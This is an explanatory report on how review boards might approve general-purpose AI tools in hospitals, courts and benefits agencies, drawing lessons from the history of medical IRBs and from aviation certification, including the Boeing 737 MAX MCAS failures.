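# Review boards for general-purpose AI in medical and legal decisions

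## What a review board decides when AI enters medicine and law

An AI review board is a standing group that examines a proposed use of artificial intelligence (AI) and decides or advises whether it should start. Hospitals, courts and public agencies now use AI in work that affects people's health, liberty and income, and a board is one way to decide which of those uses go ahead. The idea is older than AI, since research ethics boards have long had to approve studies on human subjects.

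CommonSpirit Health, a US system of 150 hospitals, has such a board. *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a panel of health executives, reports that the board's 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and other departments, and that they have rejected 17 proposed uses. They also turned away a vendor of ambient scribe software, which listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, because the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's terms on patient data. The hospital system tracks 260 active AI tools, so refusals look like the exception, though the account does not give the total number of proposals.

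### What a board examines, and who else has a say

Much of the difficulty comes from general-purpose models, which are AI models, such as large language models, that can do many tasks their makers did not list in advance. For example, the same model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can summarise a patient's chart, draft a court order or write software. Older hospital AI is narrower. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, uses the term "predictive AI" for tools that sort people into classes or give each person a risk score, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge. A board can check such a score against what happened to past patients. It has no similar check for a chatbot's responses to whatever a doctor may type, so it must first decide what it is approving.

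Review boards usually decide on one use case at a time. A use case is a single task that specified kinds of users do on specified data, with a stated effect on a decision. For example, one use case is ward nurses having a model summarise the last day's notes at shift change, so that the incoming nurse knows what to watch for. If the same nurses ask the same model whether a dose is safe, that is a different use case, and far more depends on the answer.

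A use of AI is high-impact when the output is a main basis for a decision with a legal, material or safety effect on a person. (US federal policy has its own legal definition.) For example, the use is high-impact when a benefits officer refuses a disability claim largely because of a model's summary of the medical file, but not when a judge has a model outline a speech.

The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the developer is the one that made it. UCSF Health, a San Francisco hospital system, is piloting ChatGPT with access to patient records, so UCSF is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer.

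A gate is a point that a project may not pass without the board's approval. The procedure for linking ChatGPT to Epic, the leading US patient-record system, has a natural place for one. In *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, OpenAI asks hospitals to try the link on a test system with synthetic patients, and to request the live connection only after that test succeeds. This step is a gate only if the hospital's technicians need the board's approval before they send the request. Otherwise it is an item on a technical checklist, even if they tell the board later.

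Some review boards only advise. They may examine a proposal as closely as a board that can reject it, but a manager makes the decision. It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of board a hospital has. In ONC's survey for 2024, 66 percent of hospitals with predictive AI named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it. The question was about evaluation, so the answers do not show how many of those committees could have refused a tool. Of the same hospitals, 74 percent named more than one accountable body, which leaves open who makes the final decision. Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, has no separate AI board. It added AI to the charters of its existing board committees, and mixed teams within each domain decide whether to proceed, with a target of 30 days from idea to decision.

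The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears some AI products as medical devices, and that clearance applies to the product whoever buys it. A review board decides whether one organisation will use the product for one purpose, with its own staff and data. Handler (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails*, summarises a report from a meeting of more than sixty experts, who found that the FDA has no authority over administrative software or many of the tools that support clinical decisions. Even where the agency has authority, clearance does not necessarily require evidence that patients do better. Accreditors have begun to fill some of these gaps. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI, but it is voluntary, as Garewal (2026) notes in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes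 Hold*.

Individual professionals also check single outputs. A doctor might compare a summary with the chart, or a judge might look up each case a draft cites. They can reject a sentence or a whole draft, but they cannot decide whether several thousand colleagues should have the tool, and they see its outputs only after it has been deployed.

### How far the models have spread

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers collected from 2,203 US hospitals between April and October 2025. Seventy-seven percent used generative AI, a category that includes ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and ambient scribes. The same researchers' *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) reported 31.5 percent for 2024. Its title suggests that this figure covers only models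 inside the patient-record system. If so, the fairer comparison is with the 61 percent of hospitals that had such models in 2025, which is still nearly double the 2024 share.

A hospital needs only one use of AI to be counted. The most common is the ambient scribe, at 73 percent. Forty-two percent of hospitals had AI draft messages to patients, 34 percent discharge summaries, and 33 percent chart summaries for nursing handoff. Large-scale use is less common. Garewal cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30 percent of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and 2 percent ran it across the whole enterprise.

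The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72 percent of physicians had at least one use of AI in their practice in January and February 2026, up from 48 percent in 2024. The more widely quoted figure of 81 percent includes the 9 percent who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The survey covers all AI, but the uses that grew most are typical tasks for language models. The share of physicians using AI to summarize medical research rose from 13 to 39 percent, and the share using it to summarize charts rose from 12 to 28 percent. Seventeen percent used AI to assist with diagnosis.

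Assistants with a direct connection to patient records are newer. OpenAI announced the launch of ChatGPT's link to Epic on 1 September 2026 in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), which names seven partners, including HCA Healthcare and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, or which recent laboratory results to look at first, and the answer refers back to the chart. The link is read-only, so it cannot place orders or alter the record. Stanford Medicine developed a similar assistant, ChatEHR. Another, Scout, answers free-text questions about a single patient's record in a multi-hospital academic system and links every claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examines who used Scout and for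 what, but did not retest the accuracy of its answers or track patient outcomes, so it is better evidence of demand than of benefit.

Lawyers have adopted AI about as fast as doctors. 8am (2026), a company that sells software to law firms, surveyed about 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025 and found that 69 percent used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Only 46 percent of firms had adopted such tools, so some lawyers are probably using them on their own. Most firms had no formal AI policy or training programme, according to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). Other surveys found similar rates, though their questions and respondents differed. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports 62 percent, with ChatGPT the most common tool, and Bloomberg Law's *83%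 of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports the highest figure. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70 percent of law-firm attorneys used AI at least once a week.

Judges are more hesitant. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 answers. Just over 60 percent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. The most widely used was the AI research tool in Westlaw, a legal database, at 38.4 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for ChatGPT. Only 1.8 percent (two judges) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and 4.5 percent used it to inform decisions. These figures are uncertain because fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and fifteen who reported using a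 tool in one answer said in another that they did not use AI in their work.

Practice may also have changed since then. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that in March 2026 federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and hearing questions, and that one magistrate judge in Florida had used it during a hearing to research a point that came up.

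Data on AI use by public agencies is less exact. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but these count projects and do not show what share of officials rely on a model when they decide a case.

### Harm from approving, harm from refusing

A board can fail by letting a bad deployment through or by blocking a good one.

Errors in a bad deployment can be small and easy to miss. At Intermountain, a nurse wrote in a patient's notes that cleaners had got the room ready, and a summarisation tool turned this into a statement that staff had "cleaned the patient". The slip is harmless, but a similar one in a list of medicines might not be. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to the records of a Tokyo hospital and got near-perfect results on simple retrieval but weaker ones on complex tasks. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1,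 so its error rate is out of date, but a more recent test on Finnish patient records, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), also found clinically significant errors in models that were otherwise accurate. It concluded that accuracy alone does not show whether a system is ready for clinical use. The best-known AI error in law is the invented precedent. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo she had already written herself, and the tool's version cited eleven cases, ten of which did not exist.

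Refusing a tool can also harm people. Garewal cites a study of 1,800 clinicians at five academic medical centres in which users of AI scribes saved about 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care, a modest gain per doctor that becomes large across a hospital system. CommonSpirit runs a tool that flags patients who should have screening for lung or colon cancer, and another that helps emergency departments recognise victims of human trafficking. In law, Daily Legal News (2026) reports that an American Bar Association task force found generative AI is beginning to let legal aid organisations do more work, so a refusal there could harm people who cannot pay for a lawyer. Slow review can also delay useful tools. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* reports that lawyers at the firm BCLP were eager to use AI, but the firm's capacity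 to vet tools and train people was holding adoption back.

An incident report can record the harm a bad tool does to a patient, but no file records the patient whose tumour a rejected screening tool would have caught. A board that learns only from incident reports will therefore tend to reject too many tools. CommonSpirit's chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, counters this tendency with a figure on the health system's AI dashboard showing that 120 people died in North American hospital parking lots and garages in a year. His point is that risk is everywhere in health care and that treating AI as uniquely dangerous is also a failure. This is a fair reminder to keep AI's risks in proportion, but it does not help a board judge any particular tool.

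Vendors sometimes test on a large scale, but a hospital has reason not to leave the judgement to them, because an average safety score can hide weaker results on particular tasks. For the Epic link, physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical use cases and judged 99.1 percent of responses safe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the lowest score, for medication history and safety review, was 97.9 percent on 284 tasks. That leaves about six responses without a safe rating. At the same rate, a hospital whose staff asked a thousand such questions a day would get about 21 of these responses daily, and would depend on people checking carefully enough to catch them.

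The vendor cannot know how carefully users will check the AI's output. Handler describes a sepsis alert that works flawlessly in one hospital and fails in another because staffing or workflow differs. The vendor also has a product to sell, and the experts in Handler's account saw little incentive for developers to run or share rigorous evaluations. Under OpenAI's own instructions, the hospital must confirm its agreements and approve who gets access, and clinicians "remain responsible for reviewing the underlying record".

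Individual users see one answer at a time. A doctor who asks three medication questions a day and gets a wrong answer to roughly one in fifty will go weeks between errors, and may come to trust the tool more than it deserves. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output even against contrary evidence. Checking also takes time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of a study of AI-drafted replies to patients, notes that heavy editing can take longer than writing from scratch. Many users have also had little training. In all, 27 percent of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey had no AI training from any source, and 45.5 percent of the federal judges said that their court administration had offered none.

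A board inside a hospital shares some of these weaknesses. The experts found that hospitals, like developers, have little incentive to evaluate AI tools. In the same report, former FDA commissioner Robert Califf said that no US health system could yet validate an AI algorithm once it was in use. But a board is in a better position because it can collect errors that single users would never connect, ask for tests on the hospital's own patients, and refuse a tool before anyone depends on it.

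### The hospital assistant and the legal drafting assistant

Two invented cases show what this involves in practice. In the first, a group of four hospitals wants to link a general-purpose model to its patient records and open it to every doctor, nurse and pharmacist. Staff would type questions in plain language and get answers with links to the chart. The model could read records but not change them. The applicant, the team asking the board for approval, is the group's digital department. It lists visit preparation, nursing handoff and medication review as the intended uses, but nothing in the software would stop a doctor from asking for a diagnosis. The affected persons are the patients, most of whom would not know the model exists.

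In the other, a regional court administration and the region's benefits agency want to buy a drafting assistant together. Judges would use it to draft procedural histories and orders, and benefits officers would use it to summarise claim files and draft letters granting or refusing payment. The applicants argue that a person still makes each decision because a judge or officer would sign every document. But an officer with a long queue of files may adopt the draft's reasons along with its wording. In that case the use is high-impact for the claimant, even though the applicants describe it as help with writing.

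## What review boards in medicine have achieved

Medicine has had review boards for more than sixty years. Some could deny a patient treatment or block a research study, while others could only give advice. Researchers know far more about how these boards work than about how many people they have protected.

### What each board could stop

In 1962 a committee in Seattle decided which patients with failing kidneys would get dialysis. Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, had made long-term dialysis possible two years earlier, but the city's kidney centre could treat only a few people. Doctors first ruled out patients they thought medically unsuitable. The committee's seven anonymous members, most of them laypeople, then chose among the rest. The patients they turned down would probably die.

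The doctors gave the committee no ethical criteria, so the members made up their own. That November, Shana Alexander reported in *Life* that they weighed a candidate's income, marriage, children, education and churchgoing. In a 1968 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of measuring people against its own middle-class values, and suggested that a nonconformist like Thoreau would have fared badly before it. In 1972 Congress removed most of the need for such choices by extending Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most patients with kidney failure. The committee had as much power as a board can have, and critics objected mainly to the criteria it used.

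Research boards developed separately. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the first US guidelines to protect research subjects in 1953, for its own hospital, and extended the policy to institutions it funded in 1966, according to SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on research subjects. That year, Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published 22 examples of unethical or doubtful experiments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. Beecher thought the most reliable safeguard was a conscientious investigator, and he had little faith in formal rules.

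The Tuskegee study made that position hard to hold. The US Public Health Service began it in 1932 to record how syphilis develops, and enrolled hundreds of African American men with and without the disease. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943 but that the researchers did not offer it to the men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. A panel of experts had reviewed the study in 1969 and advised the government to continue it. Nobody on the panel represented the men, and no rule set out when a study had to stop.

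Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any organisation applying for federal health funding for research on human subjects to have an institutional review board (IRB). The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1991 federal agencies turned these principles into a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule. The FDA has similar rules for research on the products it regulates, whoever funds the research. Some research falls under neither set of rules, such as a privately funded study of a new surgical technique.

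An IRB can stop a study before it enrols anyone, but hospital ethics committees, which deal with the care of individual patients, usually have no such power. These committees spread after a 1976 ruling by the New Jersey Supreme Court on Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman who had been unconscious for almost a year. The court allowed her father to have her ventilator withdrawn if her family and doctors agreed and a hospital ethics committee confirmed that she had no reasonable prospect of regaining awareness. The committee could have blocked the withdrawal, but only by disagreeing with the prognosis. Most of the committees that hospitals later created instead advise on difficult cases brought by a doctor, nurse or relative, and the doctor is free to decline their advice.

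A data and safety monitoring board can intervene after a study has begun. In many clinical trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new treatment, so the doctors cannot tell whether it is doing harm. The board sees the results broken down by treatment and can recommend stopping the trial, but the trial's sponsor makes the decision.

In the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because they believed steadier rhythms would prevent deaths. In 1989 the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended ending the test of both drugs. In the published results, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The board could see the difference because it had a comparison group and everyone's results in one place. A doctor with a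 handful of such patients could not have noticed it, because some people die after a heart attack whatever they take.

### How an IRB reaches a decision

An investigator first sends the IRB a protocol, which is the written plan of the study, and the consent form for participants. The next step is to decide how much review the study needs. Some research, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees IRBs for the US health department, advises institutions not to let investigators decide that their own work is exempt.

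Studies that pose no more than minimal risk may qualify for expedited review by one experienced member. Minimal risk means the likely harm is no greater than what people face in daily life or in a routine examination. The reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot reject it, and must send it to the full board if it looks unacceptable.

Riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board. An IRB has at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A majority of members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. A majority of those present must approve the study.

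The board can approve a study only if it meets every criterion in the regulations. The investigators must have minimised the risks, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in light of the expected benefits and the knowledge the study could produce. The investigators must also select subjects fairly, protect their privacy and obtain informed consent unless the board waives it. The Common Rule excludes from the board's assessment of risk the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

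The board then approves the protocol, requires changes or disapproves it. The institution's managers cannot override a refusal. After approval, the investigator must report unexpected problems, and the board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, a process called continuing review. Since the latest revision of the Common Rule, most studies that went through expedited review no longer need continuing review, although the FDA still requires it for research on products it regulates. The board can suspend or end a study that breaks the rules or causes unexpected serious harm.

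### What happens when many boards read one protocol

When a study takes place at several hospitals, each hospital's board may review the same document, which provides a natural test of this procedure. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes how 14 hospitals handled one protocol for a study of hospital improvement. Thirteen reviewed it independently and one accepted another institution's approval. All 14 approved the study without changing the protocol or the consent form.

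Another team had a different experience with a study of whether doctors followed a national guideline on high blood pressure. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* reports that 14 sites approved the study, one of them by expedited review, while another board refused because it judged the risk to patients too great. Laura Petersen, the investigator, could not see how following an established guideline would put patients at risk. The refusal is hard to explain by local conditions, since the guideline was national, although one refusal among so many approvals does not prove that boards are erratic.

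Such differences between boards may have influenced which patients the PARITY study covered. The study involved hospitals in low- and middle-income countries. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that 47 of 62 sites needed full board review, and that boards at 44 of 60 sites agreed to waive consent. Among hospitals that took part, 82 percent had a board that granted the waiver, compared with 47 percent of those that did not take part. National laws probably account for some of this.

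In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of US boards and found many reports of variation between boards in both process and decisions. Variation is a weak test of quality, because boards can agree even if none of them read a protocol carefully, and the same protocol may warrant different decisions in hospitals with different patients. Judging the quality of a review requires observing how the board conducts it.

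*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* recounts how Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of reviews, but in half of the reviews they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. When a study posed more than minimal risk, they did not discuss ways of reducing it in 21 percent of reviews. Members may have thought about these questions before the meeting without raising them. Still, the panels spent their effort on the document that was easiest to edit, and an AI board could easily do the same with a vendor's privacy terms or a user notice.

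Boards may also lack guidance on how to judge a study's scientific quality. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the IRB manuals and checklists of 35 US institutions for words connected with scientific quality. Nearly all mentioned study design, but only 53 percent had any term related to reducing bias, such as blinding, and 10 percent had a term related to confounders, outside factors that can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. A keyword search is crude, and a board may have expert members who need no manual. But a board cannot properly weigh risk against benefit without assessing the science, because a trial that cannot answer its research question exposes people to risk for nothing.

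### Why nobody knows how well IRBs protect people

The Government Accountability Office counted about 2,300 institutional review boards in the United States, run by about 1,800 organisations. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed 1,599 inspections, or about 133 a year. The Office for Human Research Protections completed 88, or about seven a year, and at that rate would need more than two centuries to visit every organisation it oversees.

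The two agencies' results also differed widely. Only 4 percent of FDA inspections led to the agency's most serious finding, whereas 42 percent of OHRP's found that an IRB had broken the rules. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the FDA has a milder category for problems that do not call for regulatory action. Allegations prompt most OHRP inspections, but they don't seem to explain the gap, because GAO found an even higher share of IRB violations, 52 percent, in the inspections that no allegation had prompted. A more likely explanation is that OHRP inspects more closely. Its teams read the files of 30 to 50 studies and sit in on a board meeting, while an FDA inspection covers up to three protocols.

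An inspection that found no faults would show only that a board follows the rules. The faults the FDA cited most often in its formal letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect research subjects, although official bodies had been recommending ways to do so since 1998. In an earlier GAO test, in 2009, an IRB approved a study of a medical device that GAO had invented.

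The SUPPORT trial shows why protection is difficult to measure. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 US sites gave premature babies either lower or higher levels of oxygen, both within the accepted range. Fewer babies on the lower level developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. OHRP concluded in 2013 that the IRB at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including death. It then suspended enforcement while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and had not finished that guidance ten years later. The trial led paediatricians to change their guidelines to favour the higher oxygen level. No single score can reflect both that the IRB approved defective consent forms and that it approved a study that probably saved later babies.

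The AEREO consortium, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that documenting harm to participants is easier than showing that a board prevented it. An investigator who expects an IRB to object may never write a dangerous protocol. IRBs also share the work of protecting participants with sponsors, investigators and hospital staff, so a low injury rate could be due to any of them.

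Boards and researchers have measured what is easy to count. Nine of the 11 institutional review boards (IRBs) that the US Government Accountability Office interviewed collected performance data, but most of it concerned workload, speed, customer satisfaction or compliance, and only one board surveyed research participants. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found a similar pattern in 198 papers on ethics review, of which 147 covered administrative processes and seven covered participants. The common complaint that IRBs delay useful research therefore has better data behind it than any estimate of the harm they prevent.

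GAO recommended that the health department bring experts together to find a measure of IRB effectiveness. In October 2023, SACHRP proposed defining a good IRB as one whose trained and well-supported members deliberate carefully without placing needless burdens on researchers. It suggested relying on inspections, accreditation and training for the time being, but acknowledged that these are only "proxies for quality and effectiveness". A year later, a panel discussed four possible methods in OHRP's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented because the department had held the discussions, although it had adopted no new measure.

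Inspections have changed somewhat more. The FDA found in 2024 that independent IRBs, which do not belong to the institutions doing the research, reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to visit each independent IRB at least every five years. OHRP is working on a better way to choose which boards to inspect, but reported in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing this work.

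Other countries have the same problem. The World Health Organization has published a tool with 48 indicators. *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* (Coleman, Khadem and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a basic assessment that needs few resources. An assessor checks, for example, whether the law allows a committee to suspend a study and how often the committee invites outside experts. These are sensible conditions for good review, but a committee could meet most of them and still make poor decisions. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* reports a survey of opinion, in which 51 percent of ethics committee members and 45 percent of researchers rated committees as very effective.

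IRBs may work well even though there is no measure of how well they work. Any board that applied today's criteria would have had to reject the Tuskegee study, and federal law now requires most such studies to go before a board. That is an achievement, but it does not show how much routine reviews of ordinary protocols add.

### Why an IRB usually has no say over AI deployment

A hospital with an IRB may still lack a board that reviews its AI tools, because IRBs have authority over research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the place where it was gathered. A hospital that introduces a tool to improve its own care is usually doing quality improvement, which does not need IRB approval even if the hospital collects data to see whether the tool works.

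The boundary between quality improvement and research is not sharp. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* reported in 2008 that IRBs lacked clear guidelines and so applied inconsistent and sometimes unnecessary standards to improvement projects. An AI project can also become research, for example if the hospital tests an unapproved medical device on patients or sets up a study to publish the results.

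In the first invented case, the digital department of the four-hospital group asks the IRB office whether its records assistant needs approval. The office replies that it does not, because the purpose is to help the group's own staff. A doctor then proposes to give the assistant to randomly chosen wards, compare their medication errors with those on other wards, and publish the findings. That is research, so the IRB must review it. The group could switch the assistant on for every ward without asking the IRB, but would need its approval to test rigorously whether the assistant is safe. The IRB's review would cover only the doctor's study, and the assistant would keep running after the study ended without any further review.

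Much of the IRB's procedure would still suit a separate AI board. The board could require approval before a tool goes live, include members from outside the hospital and exclude anyone with a stake in the project. Written criteria would help it avoid the Seattle committee's mistake, and regular re-review, with the power to suspend a tool, would let it correct its own mistakes. The monitoring board's method would also work if the hospital kept some wards without the assistant for a while for comparison. An AI board could also decide at the outset which harms to count, which IRBs never agreed on.

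The IRB's way of judging risk is harder to apply to the records assistant. A research protocol specifies who will take part, what will happen to them and when it will end, so the board has a fairly clear idea of what it is approving. The assistant has no end date, and its users can ask it anything. Research subjects can usually refuse to take part and still receive ordinary care, although boards sometimes waive consent, as most did for PARITY. The assistant is part of ordinary care, and a patient who does not know it exists cannot refuse it. The board would therefore have to provide some of the protection that consent gives in research.

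An AI board would also need to consider the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review. If nurses stop reading full charts because AI summaries are usually good, the harm may come years later, to patients who were never in a trial. Such harm is outside a research board's responsibility, but it may be the largest risk for a board that approves routine use.

The drafting assistant for judges and benefits officers is even further outside an IRB's authority. The court administration does no medical research and has no IRB. The benefits agency might commission a study of the assistant, but the Common Rule exempts many federally supported studies that evaluate or improve public benefit programmes. A claimant could therefore lose a disability payment because of a drafting error by a tool that no research board had the authority to examine.

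## What safety review in aviation has achieved

Aviation has better evidence than medicine that its safety system works, because crashes are public and easy to count. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. That run ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

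Safety review deserves only part of the credit for safer flying, since engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control also improved. Review also failed to prevent the crashes of two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft within five months, which killed 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from US agencies and nine foreign regulators, met because of that failure.

### The bodies that review an aircraft

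In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate once the maker has shown that the design meets the safety rules. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA can refuse either certificate, and it can ground a whole fleet later. A maker that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the parts that the change does not affect can stay under older rules. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

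A separate FAA panel, the Flight Standardization Board, evaluates how much training pilots need to move to a new model. Of the five training levels, Level A can be as little as reading a bulletin, Level B can be a computer course with a test, and Level E means time in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The board does not approve the design, but a requirement for simulator training can make an aircraft much less attractive to airlines.

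Airlines and airports also review their own operations. The *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859) of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, describes how. A safety management system is a company's routine for finding hazards, judging their risk and checking that its remedies work. A safety review board of senior managers is at the top of this system. The executive accountable for safety, usually the head of the company, chairs the board, and the safety manager attends as an adviser. The board can halt an operation because its members already run the company, but a drawback is that they are also responsible for the cost of halting it.

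After an accident, the investigators come from an agency that had no part in approving the aircraft. In the United States, this agency is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress separated it in the 1970s from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft or fine anyone. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer but does not have to follow.

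Near misses matter too, but people tend to hide them if they expect punishment. So NASA runs a confidential reporting system for US pilots, controllers and mechanics. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly.

### How Boeing came to check its own work

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so US law lets it delegate some of the work to the maker. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives examined parts of the MAX on the FAA's behalf. Most regulators delegate in some form, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider extensive delegation unsafe as long as the regulator stayed closely involved. But Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. Only 24 of those 45 were engineers, and they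 covered five Boeing aircraft families.

The FAA and Boeing divided the work of certifying the MAX into plans, each covering one area of the aircraft. The Columbian, describing a 2020 timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing in late 2013. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017, when it certified the aircraft, all 91. An FAA spokesman quoted in Halldale's *FAA-Boeing Launching MAX 2.0* denied that "self-certification" exists and pointed out that FAA staff had spent 110,000 hours on the MAX, including work on 297 test flights. Those hours do not show that anyone at the agency had properly examined the system that failed.

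*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who replied, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and its nose tended to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor on the fuselage showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one. Boeing had already built a safer version for a US Air Force tanker. That version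 used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls.

Boeing's first design of MCAS for the MAX worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

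The change made safety depend far more on the pilot. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds, after a little over one degree of movement. The original version would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. The new version could move the stabiliser for about nine seconds, and then start again.

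The four-second assumption was weak. It came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it. Boeing also had evidence against it from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". This was a good reason to test more pilots, although one slow response does not show how pilots react on average. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

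After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Some certification documents still described the earlier version. FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not, and he recommended that Boeing take over its approval. Michael Teal, the Boeing chief project engineer who approved the redesign, later told House staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

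Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The House investigators could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. The FAA official who agreed to his request did not know about it, and the Flight Standardization Board could not properly judge what training pilots needed. The FAA settled on Level B training, which it expected to take about two hours on a computer. Boeing had a strong interest in that outcome because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order.

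In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention cutting the power. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft without that information, the fault recurred, and all 189 people on board died.

That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

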